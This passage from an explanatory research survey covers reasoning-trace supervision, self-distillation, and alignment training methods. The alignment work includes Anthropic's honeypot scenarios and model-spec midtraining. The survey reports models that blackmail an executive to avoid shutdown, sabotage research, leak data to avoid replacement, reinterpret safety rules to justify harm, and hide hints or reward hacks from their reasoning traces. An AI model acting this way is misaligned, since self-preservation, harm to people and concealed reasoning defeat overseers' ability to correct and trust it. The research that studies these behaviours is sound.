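Further training on answers alone has a less clear effect on the steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that it promotes correct reasoning. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, also found fewer errors in the steps after they trained a small model this way on GSM8K. But the language model they used to find errors agreed with human labels only 57.8% of the time. They also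 point out that steps can lack obvious errors without forming a valid solution. In the maze experiments, where a program could check every step, the validity of one model's traces fell while its accuracy rose.

### Why valid steps may still be unfaithful

Better steps can be useful even if accuracy stays the same. Students can learn from a solution only if its steps are sound. Sound steps may also make wrong answers easier to detect. When Uesato and colleagues withheld the 30% of answers that a reward model scored lowest, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions, but only about threefold for the one trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer.

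Neither human step labels nor a checking program can establish that the steps produced the answer. If a model copied its total from a packing slip but wrote out textbook steps, both methods would mark the steps as correct, and process supervision would reward the model for writing them.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace off at each token in turn, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability it gave its final answer with the probability it gave after the full trace. If the model gives 15 the same probability before the first step of the bakery problem as after the last, the score is zero. They also gave a second model the trace with the answer removed, and measured whether it reached the same answer with and without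 the question.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, rewarding right answers. The answer's dependence on the trace fell on 19 of the tasks, and a second measure fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. Fine-tuning on a small set of good traces before reinforcement learning raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy. Training can therefore change how much a model relies on its trace in ways that an accuracy test would miss.

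The score can't prove whether the stated steps are a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. If the score is low, the model may still have done the same calculation internally before writing it down. A high score doesn't require a readable trace, since the models trained on shuffled traces took values from text that no reader could follow. Even a valid trace that strongly influences the answer can omit another influence, such as a hint in the prompt. Scoring the steps for validity doesn't encourage the model to mention the hint.

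## Teachers that are shown the solution

Step labels are expensive, and only a few kinds of task have a program that can check each step. Worked solutions are much easier to find. A model that has read one may be able to recognise where an attempt at the same problem goes wrong, which would give feedback on every step without labels.

An early method of this kind had a model explain answers it had been given. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for every training question. They kept the rationales that led to the right answer. Where the answer was wrong, they added the right one to the prompt as a hint and had the model try again. They then fine-tuned the original model on both kinds of rationale, without the hints, and used the improved model to write the next round of rationales.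 On CommonsenseQA, the model reached 72.5%, 12.5 points more than after training on answers alone, though it also had the benefit of writing a rationale during the test.

The student still copies these rationales, and some may depend on knowing the answer in advance, as those in the dementia study probably did. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher writes nothing for the student to copy.

### How the student learns from its own attempt

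This is the method behind the teacher-only record in the first bakery example, where training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher that has seen the solution. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student as it was before training, and its prompt also tells it to solve the problem in its own way. The loss that Zhao and colleagues use is

loss = (1/N) Σₙ Σᵥ qₙ(v) · log( qₙ(v) / pₙ(v) ),

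where N is the number of tokens in the attempt and v runs over the vocabulary. pₙ(v) is the student's probability for v, given the problem and the attempt so far, and qₙ(v) is the teacher's, given the solution as well.

Suppose the student starts the bakery problem with "4", and then wrongly writes "+". With invented probabilities, and all other tokens treated as one, the next two positions might look like this:

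| Position | Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After "4" | × | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.529 |
| After "4" | + | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.104 |
| After "4" | any other | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.035 |
| After "4 +" | 6 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.049 |
| After "4 +" | any other | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.061 |

The terms at the first position add up to 0.390 and those at the second to 0.012, and the loss is their average, 0.201. Training changes the score behind each probability in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. After "4", this difference is 0.40 for × and −0.35 for +, so training raises the score for × and lowers the score for +. After the wrong sign, the two models' probabilities are nearly equal, so the student learns little.

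Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models in this way on competition mathematics. After 100 updates, the average score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model had risen from 37.1% to 42.5%. Reinforcement learning reached 37.7% at best, even though it used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens per problem rather than one attempt of 1,024 tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gain was smaller, from 61.8% to 63.4%, and reinforcement learning reached 64.0%.

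Besides seeing the solution, the teacher had the advantage of Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a long exploratory trace before its answer. Zhao and colleagues turned this mode off for the student's attempts, so the student went straight to its answer. The student could therefore have improved by learning to reason like a model in thinking mode, whatever the solution contained.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, varied the two advantages separately. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter student's average score on three mathematics competitions without thinking mode. The student scored 19.3% before training.

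| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher not in thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The problem's own | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| Another problem's | 33.2 | 19.1 |

Only the teacher's mode made a large difference, and the best teacher was not shown the solution. Students of thinking teachers wrote responses about three to six times as long as before. In some settings, most of these responses contained a stray end-of-thinking marker, although the prompt had already closed the thinking block. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset raised the score further, to 50.0%, so self-distillation was not a particularly good way to bring out this behaviour.

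### Full solutions, bare answers and unrelated solutions

To remove this confound, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, kept teacher and student in the same mode. They trained five Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 120 competition problems. The teacher received the full solution, only the final answer, or a different problem with its solution. The table gives averages over the five models for training attempts capped at 256 and 1,024 tokens, with the change from the untrained models in brackets.

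| Teacher's prompt | Accuracy (256) | Response length (256) | Accuracy (1,024) | Response length (1,024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full solution | 50.5 (+0.9) | 16,200 | 48.6 (−1.0) | 16,400 |
| Unrelated solution | 48.9 (−0.7) | 15,400 | 48.5 (−1.0) | 18,000 |
| Answer only | 45.9 (−3.7) | 16,300 | 44.6 (−5.0) | 17,700 |

Showing the teacher an unrelated solution worked better than showing it only the answer, by 3 to 4 points, and with the longer attempts it worked as well as showing the right solution. Responses became longer in every condition, usually without becoming more accurate. The only average gain was less than one point.

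Part of the difference in results may come from the layout of the prompt, not just the relevance of the added information. The unrelated solution came before the problem as a finished example, like those in an ordinary prompt, while the bare answer came after the problem with an instruction to understand the information and then solve the problem.

Whether the answer was right made little difference to the scores. The smallest Qwen model scored 39.9% after training with correct whole-number answers and 42.2% after training with wrong answers produced by a fixed rule. OLMo's thinking model scored 57.4% and 58.9% respectively, down from 63.5% before training.

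A stronger signal was not more useful. Before training, the teacher's predictions diverged from the student's by an average of 0.016 when the teacher was shown only the answer, 0.054 when it was shown an unrelated solution, and 0.108 when it was shown the right one. Adding a full reasoning trace to the right solution raised the divergence to 0.179 but lowered the smallest Qwen student's score from 35.3% to 30.8%.

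### The thinking-switch hypothesis

*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that putting a solution in the teacher's prompt mainly changes how much the teacher reasons. A teacher that can see a complete solution has less reason to stop and reconsider. A student trained to be more like this teacher will reason less, and one trained to be less like it will reason more. The paper calls such teachers "thinking switches".

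Their experiments run both models with thinking mode off. With the plain loss, the 1.7-billion-parameter student moved closer to its teacher, and its responses shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%.

Zhao and colleagues also cap each token's contribution to the loss, because words such as "wait" and "maybe" would otherwise outweigh the mathematical ones. This cap can reverse the direction in which the loss pushes the student. He and colleagues set the cap at one ten-millionth. In the bakery example, the × row exceeds the cap and becomes a constant, so it no longer pulls the student towards ×. Under their formula, the remaining rows lower the score of × by 0.05 and raise that of + by 0.01, although the teacher strongly prefers ×. Li and colleagues' cap of 0.05 would have the same effect here, but would leave smaller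 differences unchanged.

With the tiny cap, the 8-billion-parameter student moved away from its teacher. Its responses grew from 5,800 to 13,200 tokens, and its score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

He and colleagues then deliberately reversed the training, using a target proportional to p²/q. After "4", this target gives "+" a probability of 87%, so in this example it would teach the mistake. A gentler version nevertheless raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 23.1% to 65.8% and the 8-billion-parameter model's to 73.3%. Zhao and colleagues report that both models already score about 75% on this competition in thinking mode, so the reversal probably let them use an ability they already had. With the reversal at full strength, showing the teacher unrelated solutions gave scores about 5 to 9 points higher than showing it the right ones. Training for too long made responses hit the 32,000-token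 limit before reaching an answer.

Changes in the probabilities of individual words also support the hypothesis. The table expresses He and colleagues' average changes in log probability as percentages of each word's probability without any help. An answer counts as matching if the student's attempt also reaches it.

| Next token | Solution | Matching answer | Non-matching answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
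| "wait" | 35% | 71% | 77% |
| "but" | 71% | 82% | 94% |
| "check" | 78% | 92% | 93% |
| End of response | 90% | 103% | 79% |

Showing the teacher a correct solution or an unrelated one affected mostly the same words. Of the 24 words whose probability most often changed noticeably, 23 were the same for both. When both kinds of solution noticeably changed a token's probability, they moved it in the same direction over 91% of the time.

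This is good evidence that any solution discourages reconsideration, but weaker evidence that the right one adds nothing else. A ranking of words would miss most of a solution's problem-specific effects, because a solution might make × more likely in one problem and + more likely in the next. The right solutions also changed the log probabilities of the 24 most often affected words by an average of 0.44, compared with 0.27 for unrelated solutions.

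The amount of reasoning can't be the whole explanation either. Reversed training with matching answers lengthened the smallest model's responses from 3,900 to 32,700 tokens but raised its score from 14.4% to at most 16.3%. With solutions, the score reached 39.6%. He and colleagues conclude that answers mainly affect when the model stops, while solutions affect how it reasons.

In Zhang and colleagues' Qwen experiments, every kind of reference made words of reconsideration, such as "wait", less likely, whether or not the student wrote its attempts in thinking mode. Yet training improved the students that wrote short, direct attempts and harmed those that wrote long ones. When the researchers relaxed the loss on these words, the students used them about as often as before. Suppressing these words may therefore accompany the harm without causing it.

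He and colleagues also tried a stronger teacher. A 4-billion-parameter model trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with the plain loss, with or without the solution in the teacher's prompt. Averaged over seven tests, the student's score rose from 35.6% to 53.6% when the teacher saw only the problem, and to 51.2% when it also saw the solution. Including the solution lowered scores on six of the seven tests and shortened the student's reasoning throughout training. This teacher scored 70.4% without help, so it may have had little to gain from a solution. He and colleagues did not show it unrelated solutions, so their experiment doesn't show whether the content of the solution lowered the scores or whether any solution would have.

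### Cases in which the solution helped

Some students have learned more from teachers that were shown the correct solution. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, adding the solution to a thinking teacher's prompt improved the 4-billion-parameter student's scores on all three mathematics competitions and the 1.7-billion-parameter student's scores on two. When the same models were trained on science problems, the solution didn't help the larger student and made the smaller one worse. Each condition had only one training run.

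The same study found that when the teacher was not in thinking mode, showing it another problem's solution worked better than showing it the right one. The 8-billion-parameter student's score rose from 35.6% to 67.6% with mismatched solutions and to 59.5% with correct ones. This experiment used the same tiny cap as He and colleagues, so some of the gain may have come from moving away from the teacher. But the 4-billion-parameter student moved towards the changes that the right solution made to its teacher's predictions, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

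Zhang and colleagues compared teachers that were shown a reference with a thinking teacher that was shown none. For Qwen3-1.7B, a polished solution added 1.3 points after 100 updates, but this gain was no longer significant after they corrected for testing six kinds of reference. For SmolLM3-3B, a full trace added 2.0 points after 50 updates. After 100 updates, all the SmolLM3 students did worse than the untrained model, though the one whose teacher saw the full trace lost the least. These results count against the strongest version of the thinking-switch claim, in which the solution never adds anything useful, but the benefit is small and easily lost.

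A related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, shows larger gains, but on the problems used in training. It gives the teacher one of the student's successful attempts and any error messages. Its developers reported better coding than with reinforcement learning, but they tested the model on its training problems. Adhinarta and colleagues kept half the problems out of training. Their 8-billion-parameter student improved by 18.4 points on new test cases for the training problems but lost 2.5 points on new problems, where reinforcement learning gained 3.7.

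The student also produced fewer distinct solutions to each training problem. It seems to have learned how to solve those particular problems, but not a method it could use elsewhere. In science, training on one subject lowered its average score in other areas by 7 to 17 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 1.

The clearest transfer of knowledge involves facts. Zhao and colleagues cite in-context editing, a 2025 method by Qi and colleagues that trains a model to answer without a passage as it would with the passage in its prompt. The model can then learn a fact from the passage that it had never encountered and that more reasoning could not have supplied.

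### Separating knowledge from reasoning style

The same idea could test whether a student learns a method from solutions. Every reference solution in a set of bakery problems could use an invented local rule, such as discarding one roll from every full tray, that the problems never mention. One teacher would see these solutions. A second would see solutions of similar length and style, but for problems that don't use the rule, and a third would see none. Each teacher's student would then try new problems that need the rule. If only the first teacher's student applied it, that student must have learned it from the solutions. The unrelated solutions need to be chosen carefully, because a solution to another problem can teach the same method. The students and teachers should use the same mode, and each condition needs several training runs.

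The rule would also meet Vapnik's conditions for useful privileged information, because it relates problems to answers in a way that the student can represent. The details of one solution usually don't meet them, because they contain little information about the next problem.

On ordinary problems, Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains on those that the untrained Qwen model had never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. This is consistent with training improving the model's access to an ability it already had. Gains on problems that the model had failed in every mode, even after many attempts, would be better evidence of new knowledge.

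Comparisons between students also need to control for response length. When Zhang and colleagues tested their Qwen students with thinking mode off, the one trained without references scored 10.8 points higher than the one whose teacher saw full traces, but it also wrote longer responses. When they graded only about the first 4,000 tokens of each response, the student whose teacher saw full traces scored higher.

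## Teaching Claude the reasons for good conduct

Developers can also use a teacher with extra information to train a model's conduct, which has no answer key. They add instructions or principles to a model's prompt, have it write responses, and fine-tune on those responses with the added text removed from the prompt. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. They concluded that teaching a model the reasons for good conduct matters more than teaching the conduct itself.

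### Three temptations

In 2025, Anthropic published fictional scenarios in which models from many developers sometimes did serious harm to reach a goal. In the best known, a model with a goal such as serving American interests reads a company's email and learns that Kyle, who has the authority to decommission it, is having an affair. The model can threaten to reveal the affair unless he leaves it running. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

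The other two scenarios offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for crimes. Such tests are called honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues mainly measure the average rate of misaligned actions across the three. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%. It was pretrained before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of them.

Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar setting the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs in fiction often do. In support, they found that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

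### Good conduct with and without deliberation

The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios that, much like the test, tempted the assistant to misbehave. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Fine-tuning on these reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then had Claude respond to such temptations with an extra instruction in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The best version told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The researchers again kept only transcripts in which Claude behaved well, and they removed the instruction before training. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%. The table also includes a larger version of this set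 and the advice data described below.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with the best instruction | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The number of examples doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%, because repeating some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results.

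Two of the published transcripts show what the instruction changed. Without it, an assistant that assesses damaged fishing boats summarises its situation at length, then refuses to sabotage a rival AI because doing so would compromise its integrity. With the instruction, an assistant that could falsify performance data lists its obligations, criticises the measure its employer uses, and decides to raise the problem through proper channels.

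Both assistants give a reason, so the experiment compares brief reasons with fuller ones and has no answer-only control. The second assistant also documents the problem and objects openly, which the first does not. Anthropic's shorter account describes this step as rewriting the responses to include deliberation, which suggests that only the reasoning changed. But the full account describes new responses written under a new instruction, so the actions could also have changed.

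### Advice on other people's dilemmas

A low rate of misconduct in scenarios that closely resemble the training scenarios is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built the "difficult advice" dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In each example, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant's response follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave.

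In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect 20% or 25% of the network, instead of 10%, without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, because choosing one requires knowledge of the grid and should involve the people responsible for it. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

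Producing the dataset took six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can cover.
2. Generate situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it, for instance by cutting background that a real user wouldn't give.
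5. Generate a response with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it as closely as possible.

Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misaligned actions about as much as training on the 85-million-token honeypot set. The model trained on advice also did better than both models trained on honeypots on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. This is the study's best evidence of transfer, because the assistant in the training data only gives advice and is never tempted itself.

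Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that the wider assessment matters, though the comparison is not conclusive because the two models differ in many other ways.

Omitting step 4 raised the rate of misaligned actions to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Omitting step 6 raised it to 19%, nearly as high as before training.

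Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view of the rewriting step when it adapted the pipeline to Gemini 3 Flash. It recommends reserving the most capable models for critique and rewriting, because a model's rewrite of a bad response can be better than the same model's first attempt. The team's advice-style training improved results on all four tests that differed from the training data, including a version of the agentic scenarios.

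The 19% result fits poorly with the simplest explanation, that the model only needed to see reasons. The unrewritten responses were probably full of reasons, because advice about a dilemma nearly always gives some and the model that wrote them in step 5 had been instructed to follow the constitution. Yet training on them hardly helped. With the honeypot transcripts, an instruction alone had been enough to reach 3%. The improvement after the rewrite must have come from the quality of the reasons or from something else that the rewrite changed.

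### Visible explanations and missing controls

Extended thinking, in which Claude writes a private trace before its response, was off in all these datasets. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the user can read. In the honeypot transcripts, this explanation can come before the action and guide it, much as a private trace would. In the advice data, the explanation is part of the answer, so supervising private traces cannot account for the result.

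The advice also changed what the model wrote in the blackmail scenario. By default, models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical grey area and then put their goal first. In one response after the training, the model considered five options, including blackmail and telling the leadership about the affair, and chose to comply because the company had followed a legitimate process. Nobody tested how much the action depended on this deliberation. This could be tested by cutting the deliberation off early, as Yu and colleagues did with traces.

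Rewriting a response to change its reasons can also change its length, tone and recommendation, and models easily pick up such patterns. Google DeepMind's team once tried to teach a model to ask for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible, but there were so many that the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

One control could test the effect of the reasons by having the same model rewrite every response to recommend the same action, at the same length, without explaining it. A second could attach explanations from other dilemmas, like the swapped traces in the maze experiments. The study included neither control, so it shows that the rewritten data worked much better, but not that the reasons were responsible.

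The tests are also few and now widely known. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluation, though Haiku 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four recent models from three developers on two of the published scenarios, blackmail and corporate espionage. None took the harmful action, and the paper calls for harder and less public scenarios. Anthropic (2026) has since run new simulations on frontier models from six developers to look for other kinds of misconduct.

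Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cannot rule out harmful autonomous actions in other situations, and don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. Most of their experiments used Sonnet and Haiku models, so they have no systematic evidence about the effects of scale. They also don't fully understand why several of the methods work, and warn that other developers may get different results.

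### Explaining a specification before fine-tuning

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution through documents instead of conversations. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about it, along with stories about AIs that behave well. These documents contained reasons for good conduct, but they were not about blackmail and included no responses for an assistant to copy. Training on a large set of them still reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

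Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in more detail in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. During midtraining, one copy had trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

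The cheese statements fit both values, so no number of them could show the model which one to adopt. The school problems that always ask about the last quantity have the same difficulty. In terms of the finite-class bound, the documents give the intended rule more weight before the learner sees any examples. This seems to require explicit explanation. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and including both together was not enough.

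The main experiment used scenarios in which an email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Li and colleagues wrote a specification that explains why fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. The specification also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about this specification, then fine-tuned the models on single-turn conversations.

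For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on conversations with traces but without the documents. This follows the first stage of the method that OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced for the company's o-series reasoning models. A reasoning model receives the relevant safety policies with each request and writes a trace that refers to them, followed by a response. A reward model that also sees the policies filters the results. Developers then remove the policies from the prompts and fine-tune a student model on the traces and responses, so it has to recall the policies. The policies are privileged information in Vapnik's sense, but the student is also trained to reproduce traces that state them.

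Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, later measured the released models again. The table gives percentages of misaligned actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, remeasured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, remeasured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68 | 67.4 | 54 | 50.9 |
| Fine-tuning with traces | 48 | 47.9 | 14 | 14.0 |
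| Documents, then fine-tuning with traces | 5 | 3.3 | 7 | 10.7 |

The models in the last row trained on both documents and traces, so the reported figures don't show that documents work better than traces. Adding the documents helped Qwen2.5 a great deal but Qwen3 only a little, with a remeasured difference of about three points. The comparison also leaves out the second stage of OpenAI's method, reinforcement learning with a reward model that sees the policies, so it provides little evidence about how the complete method would perform.

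Another comparison is more relevant to traces. Li and colleagues found that training on documents and then fine-tuning without traces did better on both models than fine-tuning with traces but no documents. With more fine-tuning data, traces alone caught up on Qwen3, where both approaches came close to zero. On Qwen2.5, the document approach gave comparable results with about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents.

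In a comment under the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, the research team explains that the Qwen models in this experiment had already been through instruction training, unlike the Llama models in the cheese experiment. This makes "midtraining" a slightly inaccurate term for the Qwen experiment.

### Reasons compared with more rules

Li and colleagues also controlled for the amount of text, which the Claude study did not. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules and was as long as the second. They trained on the same number of tokens for each specification.

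Adding either subrules or explanations to the rules reduced misaligned actions, so part of the benefit came from extra detail of any kind. The explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing how often the model reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm, for example by treating its own deletion as an irreversible action that a rule forbids. On Qwen2.5, the rate of such reasoning was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. On Qwen3, it was 6%, 2% and 0%.

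This is better evidence for the value of reasons than the rewriting experiment, though it covers only one specification and one kind of misconduct. All three models were also fine-tuned on traces, so the explanations supplemented trace supervision.

### When later training disagrees

Baines and colleagues tested how well the effect of training on documents persists when some of the fine-tuning data is bad. They repeated the Qwen2.5 experiment with 2% of the fine-tuning responses replaced by ones that violated the specification. Misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31% in the model that had trained on the documents, and reached 65% in the one that had not. With 20% of the responses replaced, even the model that had trained on the documents took misaligned actions as often as it had before any training.

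In the researchers' own test, a model assigned crews to trading ships. Its documents described a charter that ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest runs this year. In the fine-tuning examples, the charter's choice was always also the cheapest crew. When the two later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still described and endorsed the charter when asked.

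This result is less strange than it looks when they describe it as tens of thousands of tokens overriding 190 million. Choosing the cheapest crew fits all the examples, while following the charter fits only 98%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors should drop the charter, unless the documents have made it overwhelmingly more plausible. The result is still a practical worry, because real training data will contain some examples that contradict the specification.

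Training on explanations also generalised weakly to rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared only in the documents. After training on the documents, a 110-billion-parameter model followed these two clauses 53% of the time, up from 19%, and a 27-billion-parameter model followed them 37% of the time, up from 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples.

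Studies disagree on whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that it did, but their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about well-behaved AIs, then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training. The model did no better on agentic tests than one trained without the documents. On most of the chat tests, documents about badly behaved AIs gave similar results to those about well-behaved ones, which suggests that the subject of the documents mattered more on those tests than the conduct or reasons in them.

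Training unrelated to values can have the same effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that the advantage from its value documents disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning.

### Whether the reasons have to be traces

The advice data and the documents both improved conduct without any supervision of private traces, so such supervision doesn't seem necessary. One likely explanation is that these tests involve little calculation. In mathematics, a model works out part of the answer in its trace. A model that blackmails Kyle has usually already noticed that blackmail is wrong, and training has to change how much weight it gives to this. Any text that changes the weight may be enough. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a related finding, that training on simple reasoning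 can bring comparable gains in safety.

Reasoning traces may also stay more useful to a monitor if they are left unsupervised, and Li and colleagues suggest that using documents to teach the reasons for good conduct could help with this. But they measured only the models' conduct and the content of their reasoning, and did not test whether a monitor could learn more from unsupervised traces.

Reinforcement learning can train good conduct without target text. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual training with realistic conversations and scored the responses for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 tests that differed from the new data, the resulting model did better than one given the same amount of computation but only the usual training.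 When all the new conversations were about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of cheating at impossible coding tasks.

This counts against the view that a model must have good reasons to copy before good conduct will generalise to new situations. Reasons may still matter, though. Some of the traits concern how openly the model explains its thinking and uncertainty, so the scoring may have rewarded good explanations as well as good conduct.

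## Training models to say what influenced their answers

A model can behave well and write sound reasoning steps without mentioning what determined its answer. Researchers usually test for such omissions by asking a question twice, once unchanged and once with a cue, such as the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes to B, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention the cue.

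In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that pointed to wrong answers. Written hints led models to switch to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of these, a judge model classified the trace as openly relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to the number of parameters.

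These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young also used a second procedure, which searches for telltale phrases and sends only the remaining traces to a panel of models. Its overall rate was 82.6%. The table gives the percentage of traces that each procedure classified as containing an acknowledgment.

| Hint in the prompt | Judge model | Phrases, then panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
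| An expert believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The procedures' results differ most when the influence is an expert's opinion. A trace can mention the professor's opinion and then present the professor's answer as the result of independent analysis. Such a trace contains the right phrase but no acknowledgement that the opinion affected the answer.

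The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 74.8% of the time in Young's test, but only 39% of the time in an earlier test by Yanda Chen and colleagues that used less explicit hints. People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did.

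### Fine-tuning on written admissions

The most direct remedy is to train a model on examples of the admissions it should make. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and called the method verbalisation fine-tuning. They collected cases in which one of two cues had changed the model's answer but the trace didn't mention it. Claude Sonnet 4 then lightly edited the trace that the model had written without the cue, so that it ended in the answer the cue suggested and gave the cue as the reason. Where the cue had made no difference, they trained the model on the unedited trace.

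The next step was reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. Nine tenths of the questions contained a cue to a wrong answer, and only that wrong answer earned the reward. The table gives percentages for five cues that the fine-tuning had not included. A response counts as an unadmitted use of the cue if it follows the cue without acknowledging this in the trace.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Admissions before | Admissions after | Unadmitted use after |
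| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 11 | 88 |
| Fine-tuning to ignore cues | 4 | 1 | 99 |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43 | 94 | 6 |

All three models ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time. Verbalisation fine-tuning therefore changed how the model described its answers, but not what caused them. Teaching the model to ignore cues initially looked better, with cues influencing only 2.5% of its answers, but training with the flawed reward soon reversed this.

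Admissions rose from 43% to 94% even though the reward never took the trace into account. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already discusses cues can most easily learn to exploit them by reasoning about them openly. In another run, they left three cues out of both stages, and the model still admitted using these 74% of the time. It used them without admitting it in 15% of its responses, compared with 63% after reinforcement learning alone.

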